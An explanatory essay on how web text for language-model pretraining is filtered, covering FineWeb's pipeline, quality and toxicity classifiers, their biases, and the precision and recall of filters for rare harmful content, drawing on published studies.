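# How accurately classifiers filter the web text used to train language models, and how that control compares with a human canon

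## How is web text filtered before a language model is trained on it?

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, called its pretraining corpus. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant. Most of the corpus comes from the web, and open corpora usually take their web text from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of web pages since 2007. The archive contains encyclopedia articles and recipes, but also navigation menus, spam, gibberish, pornography and a lot of duplicated text. Developers therefore use filters, which are automatic rules or models, to decide which documents to keep.

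Schools, churches and publishers make a similar selection for human readers when they choose a canon, a body of works they want people to read and hand on. How the two compare depends on what the filters do, which is easiest to see with a single web page.

### From crawl to corpus

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, made FineWeb by filtering 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The result is an English corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents each filtering step. The *FineWeb Datasheet* prints a sample record that passed them all, a page about a dessert of peanut cream over jam that Common Crawl fetched on 15 October 2021.

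The first step is text extraction. The archive stores each page as raw code and as plain text, but the plain-text version kept too many menus. Penedo and colleagues therefore extracted the text again from the raw code with an open-source tool, and a model trained on the result performed clearly better. Next, a list of blocked addresses removes every page on known adult sites. A small language-identification model then scores each page for being English, and pages below a threshold of 0.65 are removed. Further rules, borrowed from DeepMind's MassiveText corpus, check features such as length, the presence of common function words and the amount of repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remain after these steps.

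The software then removes duplicate pages, keeping one copy chosen at random. It breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and reduces these to 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any one group. If s is the share of their combined sequences that both pages contain, the chance that they count as duplicates is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. This is about 5% for pages that overlap by half, 77% at three quarters and 92% at four fifths.

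Removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once worked badly. It removed 90% of the text in one snapshot from 2013, and when Penedo and colleagues trained separate models on the kept and removed text, the removed text (minus its internal duplicates) produced the better model. The kept text contained many adverts and incoherent keyword lists, presumably because good pages tend to stay online, appear again in later crawls and so get removed as duplicates. They went back to deduplicating each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens.

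Some of the remaining rules come from C4, an earlier corpus that Google researchers built. Penedo and colleagues rejected C4's most effective rule, which drops every line without a closing punctuation mark and by itself removed around 30% of all tokens. To find gentler rules, they computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse sample of text, picked 16 cut-offs where the two samples diverged, tested these by training models on the filtered text, and kept three. FineWeb drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if a tenth or more of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The dessert page evidently had enough proper sentences to pass, but a page containing only a poem in short lines would fail the last test. After these filters, FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens.

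Some corpora are filtered with word lists or toxicity classifiers, though FineWeb's recipe includes neither. A word-list filter removes any page or sentence that contains a listed word, whatever the context; C4's builders discarded every page with a word from a list of "bad words". A toxicity classifier is a model trained on human labels to score text as hateful, obscene or abusive, and the builders of Dolma, another open corpus, combined one with rules. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual order as quality filtering, deduplication, then toxicity filtering. Cruder tools are still in use; *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model for mobile devices, lists a profanity filter and a set of blocked addresses that covers adult sites, malware and fake news.

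The last and most drastic step uses a quality classifier, which scores how closely a document resembles a chosen set of good texts, or how educational another model would rate it. Penedo and colleagues built a classifier of the second kind, which scores pages from 0 to 5, and kept only pages that scored 3 or more. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, holds 1.3 trillion tokens, so this step discards about 91% of FineWeb. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a web report on the same work, also describes a looser version that keeps pages scoring 2 or more and holds 5.4 trillion tokens, about four trillion more.

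The argument for discarding so much text is based on benchmark scores. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a multi-subject test, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for a model trained on the same amount of text from FineWeb. Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) object in *GneissWeb* that corpora filtered by a single classifier lose around 90% of their text and may be too small for the long first stage of training. Their team at IBM instead combined several filters and kept 10 of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

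### Why the classifiers are small and nobody reads the result

The classifiers in these pipelines are much smaller than the language models trained on the filtered text, mainly to limit the computation needed per document. To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a large model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, grade 460,000 pages. They then trained a linear regression to predict those grades from the output of a small embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Even this simpler classifier took 6,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips to process all 15 trillion tokens. The large model would have taken roughly 1.5 million GPU-hours, assuming two operations per parameter per token and 400 trillion operations a second per chip.

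Emami Gohari and colleagues chose fastText, a text classification library, partly for its efficiency and partly because earlier researchers had found that a carefully trained fastText classifier could work better than asking a large model whether a document is helpful.

The web text collected to train a language model can be far too much for a person to read. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering 245 billion raw pages for an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion pages, which would take one person about 185,000 years to read at a minute each, without sleep. The English portion came to 101 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates cut it to 47 trillion, rule-based filtering to 15 trillion, and a quality classifier to 6.7 trillion.

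People check filters partly by reading samples, as Reflection's staff did when they inspected what each leading candidate rule would remove before adopting it. But the most important test is a training run. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 small models, using roughly 80,000 chip-hours, and kept the filters whose output produced better benchmark scores. This is a sensible way to find out whether a filter helps on average, but it is unlikely to reveal that a filter removes nearly all of some small body of good writing if the benchmarks don't cover that writing.

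Standard filtering rules can remove most of the text in a specialised collection. When Reflection applied the usual MassiveText-style filters to its finished collections of mathematical, scientific and programming web pages, they would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes the same problem with specialised pages. It measured each rule's accuracy on samples, dropped five rules and loosened three more, including one whose minimum share of alphabetic characters fell from 80% to 26%. Both teams looked for these losses because they wanted technical text, and losses of other kinds of page go unchecked unless someone wants those pages too.

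### Counting the mistakes

Every filter sorts pages into four groups.

| | Filter removes the page | Filter keeps the page |
|---|---|---|
| **Page is of the targeted kind** | Correct removal (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| **Page is not of the targeted kind** | Mistaken removal (false positive) | Correctly kept (true negative) |

Precision is the share of removed pages that belong to the targeted kind. Recall is the share of all targeted pages that the filter removes. The false positive rate is the share of untargeted pages that it removes, and the base rate is the share of all pages that belonged to the targeted kind before filtering. A stricter threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision.

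A filter can have a low false positive rate (the share of clean pages it removes) and still have low precision (the share of removed pages that are actually bad) if bad pages are rare. Reflection describes two filters for scanned documents, one for pages where the transcription software got stuck repeating itself and one for blank pages. Both wrongly remove 0.06% of clean pages, but precision is 89.5% for the repetition filter and 98.2% for the blank-page filter. The gap is mainly due to how common each fault is. These figures and the reported recall (92.0% and 96.5%) imply that about one page in 180 has the repetition fault, while about one in 30 is blank. If only one page in 10,000 had the repetition fault, the same filter would remove 92 bad pages and about 600 good ones per million, a precision of 13%.

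Harmful text is harder to filter than blank pages because people disagree about what counts as harmful. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited a safety classifier on web text from Dolma 3, a successor to Dolma. Of 975 documents that the classifier had scored as severely harmful, the audit confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical mistakes were domain-registration records, chemical safety data sheets and source code. The project used the scores to annotate pages rather than delete them. Deleting every page with the top score would have removed mostly harmless text.

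Recall is harder to measure than precision, because someone has to search the kept pages for ones the filter should have removed, and a random sample may contain very few of them. To get around this, Reflection's staff oversampled pages that looked risky, then weighted the results back to the true proportions. Measured accuracy also depends on who supplies the correct answers. The FineWeb-Edu classifier reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82% on pages outside its training set, but Penedo and colleagues treated the large model's grades as correct, so the score measures agreement between two models and involves no human grades.

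### What developers disclose

An outsider needs the removed pages to measure a filter's precision, and both the removed and the kept pages to measure its recall. Neither set is available for most commercial models.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveys 55 technical reports on English language models and sorts developers' ways of dealing with harmful text before training into eight kinds. Two of them select text rather than filter it. Some developers train only on authoritative sources, as Google did when it built BERT from Wikipedia and books, while others seed the corpus with pages that people have vouched for, such as links that Reddit users upvoted at least three times. Four more kinds use quality classifiers, toxicity classifiers, rules (including word lists) and blocked addresses. A few developers involve people directly. The builders of the BLOOM model's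 corpus, for example, held hackathons at which language communities listed sites worth crawling. The eighth kind, "safety policy", is hardly a method, since it rests on the developer's own assessment. Google's report on Gemini, for instance, mentions safety filtering based on the company's policies.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of a filtering strategy for ten more models, including GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, so the omission means little for them. The public doesn't know how the training data for the other eight was filtered, if it was.

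Stranisci and Hardmeier, who surveyed how developers filter harmful text, argue that developers became more open about filtering and then less so. In their account, the first developers ignored harmful text. After Emily Bender and colleagues published a well-known critique of large language models in 2021, others documented their filters and released the code. More recent developers have shifted their effort to later stages of training and describe filtering in a few generic phrases. This chronology is only approximate, because C4, one of the examples of openness, came out before the critique. The survey also includes no models newer than 2024. Still, people who build open corpora also report a lack of openness. Penedo and colleagues write that developers often treat their curation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets", and Emami Gohari and colleagues noted in 2025 that the corpora behind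 leading models such as Llama 3 were still not public.

Reports from 2026 vary a good deal in how much they disclose about filtering. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, promise full insight into the data preparation behind an Italian model and present their documentation as part of complying with the EU's AI Act. *From Data to Device* prints filter code in an appendix. Reflection gives far more detail than most, including token losses at every stage, but covers harmful content in a single paragraph, stating that automated filtering removed "not safe for work" material and scrubbed sensitive personal data. That paragraph gives no precision, recall or count of removed pages, so readers can't tell how often Beam's filters mistake a medical page for pornography, although they can find out how often the filters mistake a clean page for a blank one.

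Nobody outside the company could repeat Beam's filtering, even with the model's weights, because it depends on a proprietary parser, in-house classifiers and crawls from third-party suppliers. For closed models, outsiders don't have the weights either. Researchers therefore measure filtering errors in open corpora such as C4, Dolma and FineWeb. Applying their findings to commercial models means assuming that those models' developers use similar filters with similar faults. That assumption seems plausible, because builders of open corpora freely borrow each other's rules.

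An editor who rejected more than twenty harmless manuscripts for every one that deserved it would soon lose the job. But a rejected author can ask the editor for a reason or try another publisher. A web page that scores below a filter's threshold is left out of the model's training data without anyone having decided against it, and where developers share rules and word lists, it may well be left out of the next model's training data too. Does a filter that errs in this way have less control than a human editor over what is learned, or more?

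## What does a quality classifier select?

How much a filter controls what a model learns depends on which pages it selects. Anyone can check this for a word list by reading the list. A quality classifier is harder to inspect, and the standard it applies can differ a good deal from the one its developers intended.

### Two ways to define good text

OpenAI filtered the web text for GPT-3 with a classifier trained on examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes the classifier as a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a page, here mostly the words it contains, and converts the total into a probability. The positive examples, or reference set, came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The negative examples were random pages from unfiltered Common Crawl, and nobody had judged them to be bad.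 The score therefore estimates how likely a page is to come from the reference set rather than from the web at large.

OpenAI's filter selected pages partly at random instead of using a fixed threshold. For each page, the software drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus the score. A page with score s survives with probability 1 / (2 − s)ᵅ, where α sets the strictness. The Pile, an open corpus, used OpenAI's rule with α = 3. At that setting, a page scoring 0 has a 12.5% chance of survival, a page scoring 0.5 has a 30% chance, and a page scoring 1 always survives. *The Pile* (2021) reports that 24% of pages got through, and that α = 9 would have let through 6%. For GPT-3, filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*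 (2021), and the remaining text made up 60% of the model's training data.

Four years later, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, kept the basic design but changed the reference set. DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is a competition in which teams select training data from the same crawl and train the same models on it. The organisers trained their own classifier, using the fastText library, on about 400,000 documents, half good examples and half random web pages. They kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores. Some of the good examples were popular answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The rest came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses for training assistants. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that this reference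 set consists mostly of questions and answers, with little encyclopedic or book-style prose.

The change made a large difference. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on the top 10% of pages according to each of four reference sets. The first column of scores is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. Random guessing gets about 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question.

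| Reference set | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit (similar to GPT-3) | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia only | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Pages linked from Reddit only | 34.7 | 25.0% |

Encyclopedia articles and books, which most people would pick as examples of good writing, made a worse reference set than forum answers and synthetic instructions.

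FineWeb-Edu's classifier imitates Llama 3's grades for educational value instead of relying on a reference set. Penedo and colleagues instructed Llama 3 to grade each page by adding points for each criterion it met. They also told it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge, so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. They trained the classifier on 410,000 graded pages and checked it on the other 50,000. The threshold of 3 improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and was a compromise between those tests and others such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

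Both designs are still in use. Ciarfaglia and colleagues included FineWeb-Edu in the training data for their Italian model in 2026. Emami Gohari and colleagues combined the two designs by running DCLM's classifier alongside one they trained partly on pages that a language model had graded as highly educational.

### What the score measures

With a reference set, a little algebra shows what the classifier rewards. Let p_ref(x) be the density of documents like x in the reference set, meaning roughly how common they are there, and let p_crawl(x) be their density in the crawl. Suppose the training examples contain equal numbers of each. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from the reference set is

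s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by p_crawl(x) gives s = r / (1 + r), where r = p_ref(x) / p_crawl(x). This r is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as common such documents are in the reference set as in the crawl. Since r / (1 + r) equals 1 − 1 / (1 + r), it rises with r, so ranking pages by score gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood ratio. Training on unequal numbers of examples from the two sets would change the scores but not the order.

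This means that a page can score highly without being typical of the reference set. It only has to be even less typical of the web. Take two documents, and suppose that a filter uses The Pile's random rule:

| | Density in reference set | Density in crawl | Likelihood ratio | Score | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 30% |
| Document B | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 | 77% |

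Document B is only a quarter as typical of the reference set as document A, yet it scores far higher. If the reference set were Wikipedia, A might be a short biography of a footballer, which is common both there and everywhere else, and B might be an article on an obscure branch of algebra. A filter that keeps only the top 10% of pages could easily discard A and keep B.

The formula describes an ideal classifier. A real one works from word counts or embeddings and picks up whatever separates the two sets of examples, whether or not it relates to quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), an Apple and Oxford study that also sets out the likelihood-ratio argument, reports an example. Documents in OpenOrca, a popular reference set of instructions and answers, are shorter than most web pages, so a classifier trained on it scored short pages higher.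 Changing the selection of OpenOrca examples didn't remove this bias. It disappeared only when the researchers also used short pages as the negative examples.

Format may have a similar effect in DCLM. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilt the DCLM classifier, examined pages with surprising scores and concluded that the classifier may have learned to treat news articles, and other text not in question-and-answer form, as low quality. This evidence is more suggestive than conclusive, because the paper promotes a rival method and relies on outliers. But the formula predicts the same result. News is common on the web and rare in DCLM's reference set, so its likelihood ratio should be low however well it is written.

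### Does filtering bring a corpus closer to its reference set?

The usual justification for this kind of filtering is that developers would train on the reference set itself if it were large enough, and that the classifier finds them more text like it. To test this, Nait Saada and colleagues filtered a large web corpus, RedPajama-V2, using five reference sets at many levels of strictness, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science test, and how well it predicted the text of the reference set used for its filter.

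Accuracy generally rose as the filter got stricter. But when the reference set was mathematical web pages, very strict filtering lowered accuracy, probably because the remaining pages were too specialised.

For four of the five reference sets, however, the models' prediction of the set improved at first and then got worse, often after only mild filtering. For two of them, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. The exception was ARC-Easy itself, where using the test questions as the reference set improved both measures together.

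They explain this with the likelihood ratio. Documents in the reference set that resemble ordinary web pages also score low, so a strict filter removes similar documents from the crawl. In effect, the classifier filters its own reference set. To check this, they split one reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by score. As filtering got stricter, models kept getting better at predicting the top group and got much worse at predicting the bottom one. Averaging over all ten groups reproduced the overall pattern.

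This could explain why benchmark scores improve anyway, since the top groups were also the most similar to ARC-Easy. Further training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved a larger model's ARC-Easy accuracy, but the same amount of training on the full set didn't.

They also tested whether a bigger reference set would make the filter unnecessary. They used OpenOrca to select 20% of the crawl as a new reference set, which was big enough to train a model on directly. That model reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier on the same set and used it to select the top 1% of pages, and a model trained on those pages reached 53.8%. So filtering helped even when good text was not in short supply.

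Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from removing bad pages, rather than from finding pages that resemble the good ones. That seems right, but they also say that reference documents resembling the crawl are probably of lower quality, because the crawl is so noisy. Their evidence is mostly that such documents are less useful for a science test. The footballer's biography also resembles the crawl, and there may be nothing wrong with it. The models were also small, and most of the accuracy results come from one benchmark.

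The same team tested a definition of quality that doesn't depend on benchmarks: one dataset is better than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second better than a model trained on the second does. The definition mostly worked as intended on text they had damaged by shuffling its words, with models trained on less shuffled text better at predicting even the more shuffled text. Pages sorted into bands by classifier score showed no such order. Bands in the middle beat both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, possibly because the middle bands are more varied.

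### How much is style?

The educational classifier avoids the likelihood-ratio problem because it never compares a page with the crawl, but it can still respond to how a page is written. To measure this, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, asked a large language model to rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles without changing the information, then scored both versions.

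Rewriting raised the mean score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier from 1.19 to 1.49. Scores from two similar NVIDIA classifiers rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. The paper's abstract gives about 7% as the share of rejected pages that passed FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3 after rewriting, but the body gives 6%, with just over 7% for one of the NVIDIA classifiers. Either share is large for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of its input, although the 9% is measured in tokens rather than pages. In a second test, with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every area.

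It's hard to say how much of the increase is due to style alone. A model that turns a messy web page into an encyclopedia entry will tend to drop menus and slogans and may tidy up the explanation, which could make the page more educational. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz accept that the rewriting introduces errors and that their figures are approximate. They also didn't train a language model on the pages that got through, so the experiment doesn't show whether admitting them would do any harm. It does show that someone could improve a text's chances of getting into a training corpus by rewriting it, which is the risk they emphasise.

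Part of the problem may be the grades the classifier learned from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students grade 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, with three students per page. Their grades averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1, a close relative of the model that graded the pages for FineWeb-Edu. This average can't be generalized to the whole web, because the sample came from pages with the largest gaps between original and rewritten scores. The sample was also spread evenly over the model's grades, so it contained far more highly graded pages than a random sample would, and pages chosen for one grader's high grades usually get lower grades from a second.

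### Whose writing scores well?

A classifier that prefers one style of writing also favors the people who write that way. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* using American high-school newspapers, which are roughly the same kind of publication but come from very different places. OpenAI hadn't released the GPT-3 filter, so the researchers rebuilt it from the published description. Their version distinguished reference text from Common Crawl text with 92% accuracy. They used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, and matched the schools to data on the surrounding area.

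Articles from schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Gururangan and colleagues found that each effect was modest after controlling for the others. The average score rose by one percentage point with a doubling of local home values, a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with a degree, or a 14-percentage-point increase in the urban share of the population.

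The effects add up, however. The coefficients imply a gap of about 13 points between a school in an entirely urban county, where 80% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, and one in an entirely rural county, where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. Under The Pile's random rule, raising an article's score from 0.25 to 0.38 would increase its chance of being kept from about 19% to 24%.

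Together, the local factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools. The classifier's only input is the text of an article, so location can affect the score only through what students write about and how they write it. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. A short first-person piece about the school canteen would score badly at any school, but students at some schools may write more of those. The sample covers only schools that used one website template, which probably leaves out the poorest schools and some of the richest.

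If the filter favoured good writing, and richer schools simply had more of it, its scores should also agree with other judgements of quality. Gururangan and colleagues tried three:

- **Factual accuracy.** They scored about 17,600 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers had rated as reliable or unreliable. The two groups had no detectable difference in their scores.
- **Exam marks.** Across 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question mattered far more. In a regression by Gururangan and colleagues, essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 points above the baseline question, while essays on whether to travel in a group, which tend to draw on personal experience, scored 2 points below it.
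- **Literary prizes.** Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and drama scored lower than fiction and non-fiction. They also scored lower than a collection of self-published novels.

Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that none of these is a perfect measure of quality either, noting that 84% of Pulitzer Prizes up to 2016 had gone to white authors and 84% to men. But a filter that measured anything like good writing should agree with at least one of the three more than this.

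### "Quality" as benchmark performance

Developers can reply that they never meant to judge writing. In this field, good data is data that produces a better model, as measured by benchmarks. The DCLM competition ranks each dataset by how well a model trained on it performs on up to 53 tasks.

There is strong evidence that filtering works in this sense. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 model of similar size scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computation to train. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality had "only limited value" for picking out good training data. Keeping the pages that other pages were most likely to link to, a rough measure of what people on the web value, gave worse results than using no quality filter. Adding Wikipedia, books and scientific papers to DCLM's filtered web text also lowered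 the average score slightly. Replacing the classifier with a prize jury would probably produce a worse model by these measures.

The reply is weaker for the older filter that Gururangan and colleagues examined. In DCLM's comparison, a GPT-3-style reference set scored 3.5 points lower than the newer one. Leo Gao, in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), applied GPT-3's method at six levels of strictness and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of the resulting text. Aggressive filtering made the models worse at benchmark tasks. So when applied strictly, this filter may fail even by the developers' own definition. However, the findings about wealth and location may not carry over to DCLM's classifier, which learned from forum answers and synthetic instructions instead of news and Wikipedia.

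Which data is best also depends on the benchmark. Nait Saada and colleagues found no reference set that was best on every task, although DCLM's did fairly well on all of them. FineWeb-Edu's threshold is a compromise for the same reason. "Better on benchmarks" therefore always means better on the benchmarks someone chose.

If benchmark scores define quality, the best filter should be one that selects pages resembling the benchmarks, and this seems to be true. The best reference set for ARC-Easy was ARC-Easy itself. A newer method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), explicitly scores pages on their similarity to benchmark questions. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports an average benchmark score of 53.8% with BETR, against 51.4% with DCLM's reference set. This makes the developers' definition somewhat circular, because a filter that selects text resembling a test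 will appear effective when judged by that test. Nait Saada and colleagues warn that gains on a targeted benchmark reduce generality.

Penedo and colleagues chose FineWeb's eight benchmarks because they wanted tests on which small models beat random guessing, improve steadily during training and get similar scores when trained on different samples of the same data. None of these criteria concerns what people use language models for, and the paper suggests that an evaluation closer to real use might be more reliable.

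The FineWeb team's own analysis gives some idea of what the benchmarks miss. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages about education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, law, entertainment, travel and property. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu is better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, while one trained on FineWeb is better at predicting the general web, including Reddit, 4chan and tweets in African American Language. All eight benchmarks are multiple-choice, and none tests whether a model can write a poem or follow an argument on a forum.

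## How much innocent text does a filter remove for each target it catches?

A quality classifier keeps the highest-ranked pages, but a filter for harmful text has to find a small minority of pages. When the targeted pages are rare, precision falls even if the filter makes few mistakes, as happened with Reflection's document filters.

### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose that harmful documents make up a share b of the crawl (the base rate), and that a filter has recall r and false positive rate f. The harmful documents it removes then make up b × r of the crawl, and the innocent documents it removes make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

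precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

If one in 1,000 documents in a crawl of 10 billion is harmful, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 9 million of the 10 million harmful documents. It also removes 99.9 million of the 9.99 billion innocent ones, or about 11 for each harmful document it catches, so its precision is about 8%.

Developers can make the filter remove less text by raising the harm score required for removal. The second column assumes that this cuts recall to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.1%.

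| | Recall 90%, false positive rate 1% | Recall 60%, false positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 9 million | 6 million |
| Harmful documents missed | 1 million | 4 million |
| Innocent documents removed | 99.9 million | 10 million |
| Precision | 8% | 38% |
| Innocent documents removed per harmful one | 11 | 1.7 |

The cautious setting keeps about 90 million more innocent documents but lets through 3 million more harmful ones. That's probably worthwhile if the harm is swearing, but not if it's instructions for making a pathogen. *FLUX* (2026) describes the same trade-off in quality filtering and tries to reduce it by running two classifiers that favour different kinds of page.

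Developers often set the threshold by how much text they are willing to lose. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a list of terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator" to remove writing about AI in conflict with humans. The researchers wanted the list to catch all 230 of their labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the training data. Perfect recall on examples that guided the list's design is weak evidence of its recall on other pages. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) ranked pages by medical content and removed the top ones until it had cut 20% of the corpus.

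A filter can't catch more targets than exist, so its precision can be at most the base rate divided by the share of documents it removes. If one document in 1,000 is a target and the filter removes 5% of the crawl, precision can't exceed 2%, however good the classifier is. Medical text is common enough that removing a large share of documents makes more sense. A classifier in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) flagged 18% of documents as medical, though only about half the text in them was medical.

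### Why test scores don't carry over to the web

Targets usually make up a far larger share of a test set than of the web. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) reports how this affected an attempt to collect web text in hundreds of rare languages for Google. The filter kept the pages it caught instead of removing them, but the same formula applies. The language-identification models averaged an F1 score of over 90% on test sets with equal amounts of each language, but for many of the rarer languages, only around 5% of the text collected from the web was in the right language. Half of the "Oromo" text consisted of English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because the word's letter sequences are common in Oromo.

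Caswell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical language that has 10,000 pages among 100 billion. A filter with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01% would find 9,900 of those pages, along with 10 million in other languages.

*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes FineWeb's multilingual successor, reports measurements for three languages. For each one, native speakers read 2,000 random documents that the software had assigned to that language. The team then used a word list to keep only documents containing words distinctive of the language.

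| Language | Precision before the word list | Precision after | Recall of the word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki (spoken in Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

The recall figures are less reliable than they look. Only 42 of the 2,000 documents labelled "Gilaki" were really in Gilaki, and the list kept 40 of them, which gives a recall of 95.2%. This figure also leaves out any Gilaki pages that the software had already assigned to another language.

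Comparable figures for harmful text are harder to find. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had two experts label 491 Common Crawl pages, then scored the pages with Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity classifier. Of the pages it flagged, 80% were toxic (its precision), and it caught 51% of the toxic pages (its recall). But about a third of the test pages were toxic, while the researchers estimate that only 2.1 to 4.1% of real web corpora is.

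The test results imply a false positive rate of about 6.6%, so the formula gives a precision of roughly 14 to 25% at the real base rate. This is probably too low, because most of the harmless test pages discussed harmful subjects, such as extremism or self-harm, and ordinary pages are easier to classify. If the only pages wrongly removed were harmless ones about such subjects, which make up 3.4 to 10.6% of the web corpora, precision would be between 50 and 86%. The published figure of 80% is therefore weak evidence of how many of the pages that Perspective removed from a crawl would be toxic. Many of the mistakes made by Mendu and colleagues' own classifiers were on news reports that described hateful or violent acts without endorsing them.

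Random samples of tweets give similar results. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 tweets from a single day and found that 0.7% were hateful. The average precision of detection models, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 87.2% on purpose-built test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Many high-scoring tweets were offensive but not hateful, and others quoted someone else's hate speech.

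A filter's precision depends heavily on the choice of classifier, as well as on how rare the target is. *NaijaHate* (2024) found that 0.16% of Nigerian tweets were hateful, compared with 31% of the examples in English hate speech datasets, yet it still reports an average precision of 34%. In HateDay's Nigerian sample, the best open model reached 30.9% and Perspective reached 8.6%, although the base rate was the same for both.

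A test set can also make a filter look worse than it is. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a list of 6,178 biological terms for removing text that could help someone make a biological weapon. On the project's test set, the list had 98% recall and 44% precision, which implies it flagged about 69% of the harmless documents. Many of these were ordinary biology papers, which use the same vocabulary. On the web text used for training, the list flagged only 8.4% of all documents, so its false positive rate there can't have been higher than that.

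The classifier that scores best on test documents may not improve a filter for real text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways for Anthropic to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using test documents written by an AI model. A large model with written instructions had the highest F1 score, 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a small model trained on examples. But on real pretraining text, adding the large model as a second check made the filter less effective than the small model alone. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

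### An audit of flagged pages

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports an audit of a safety classifier that scores documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, rescored a sample of the documents the classifier had scored 5. It rated only 2.7% of them severe and 61% benign (a score of 0 or 1).

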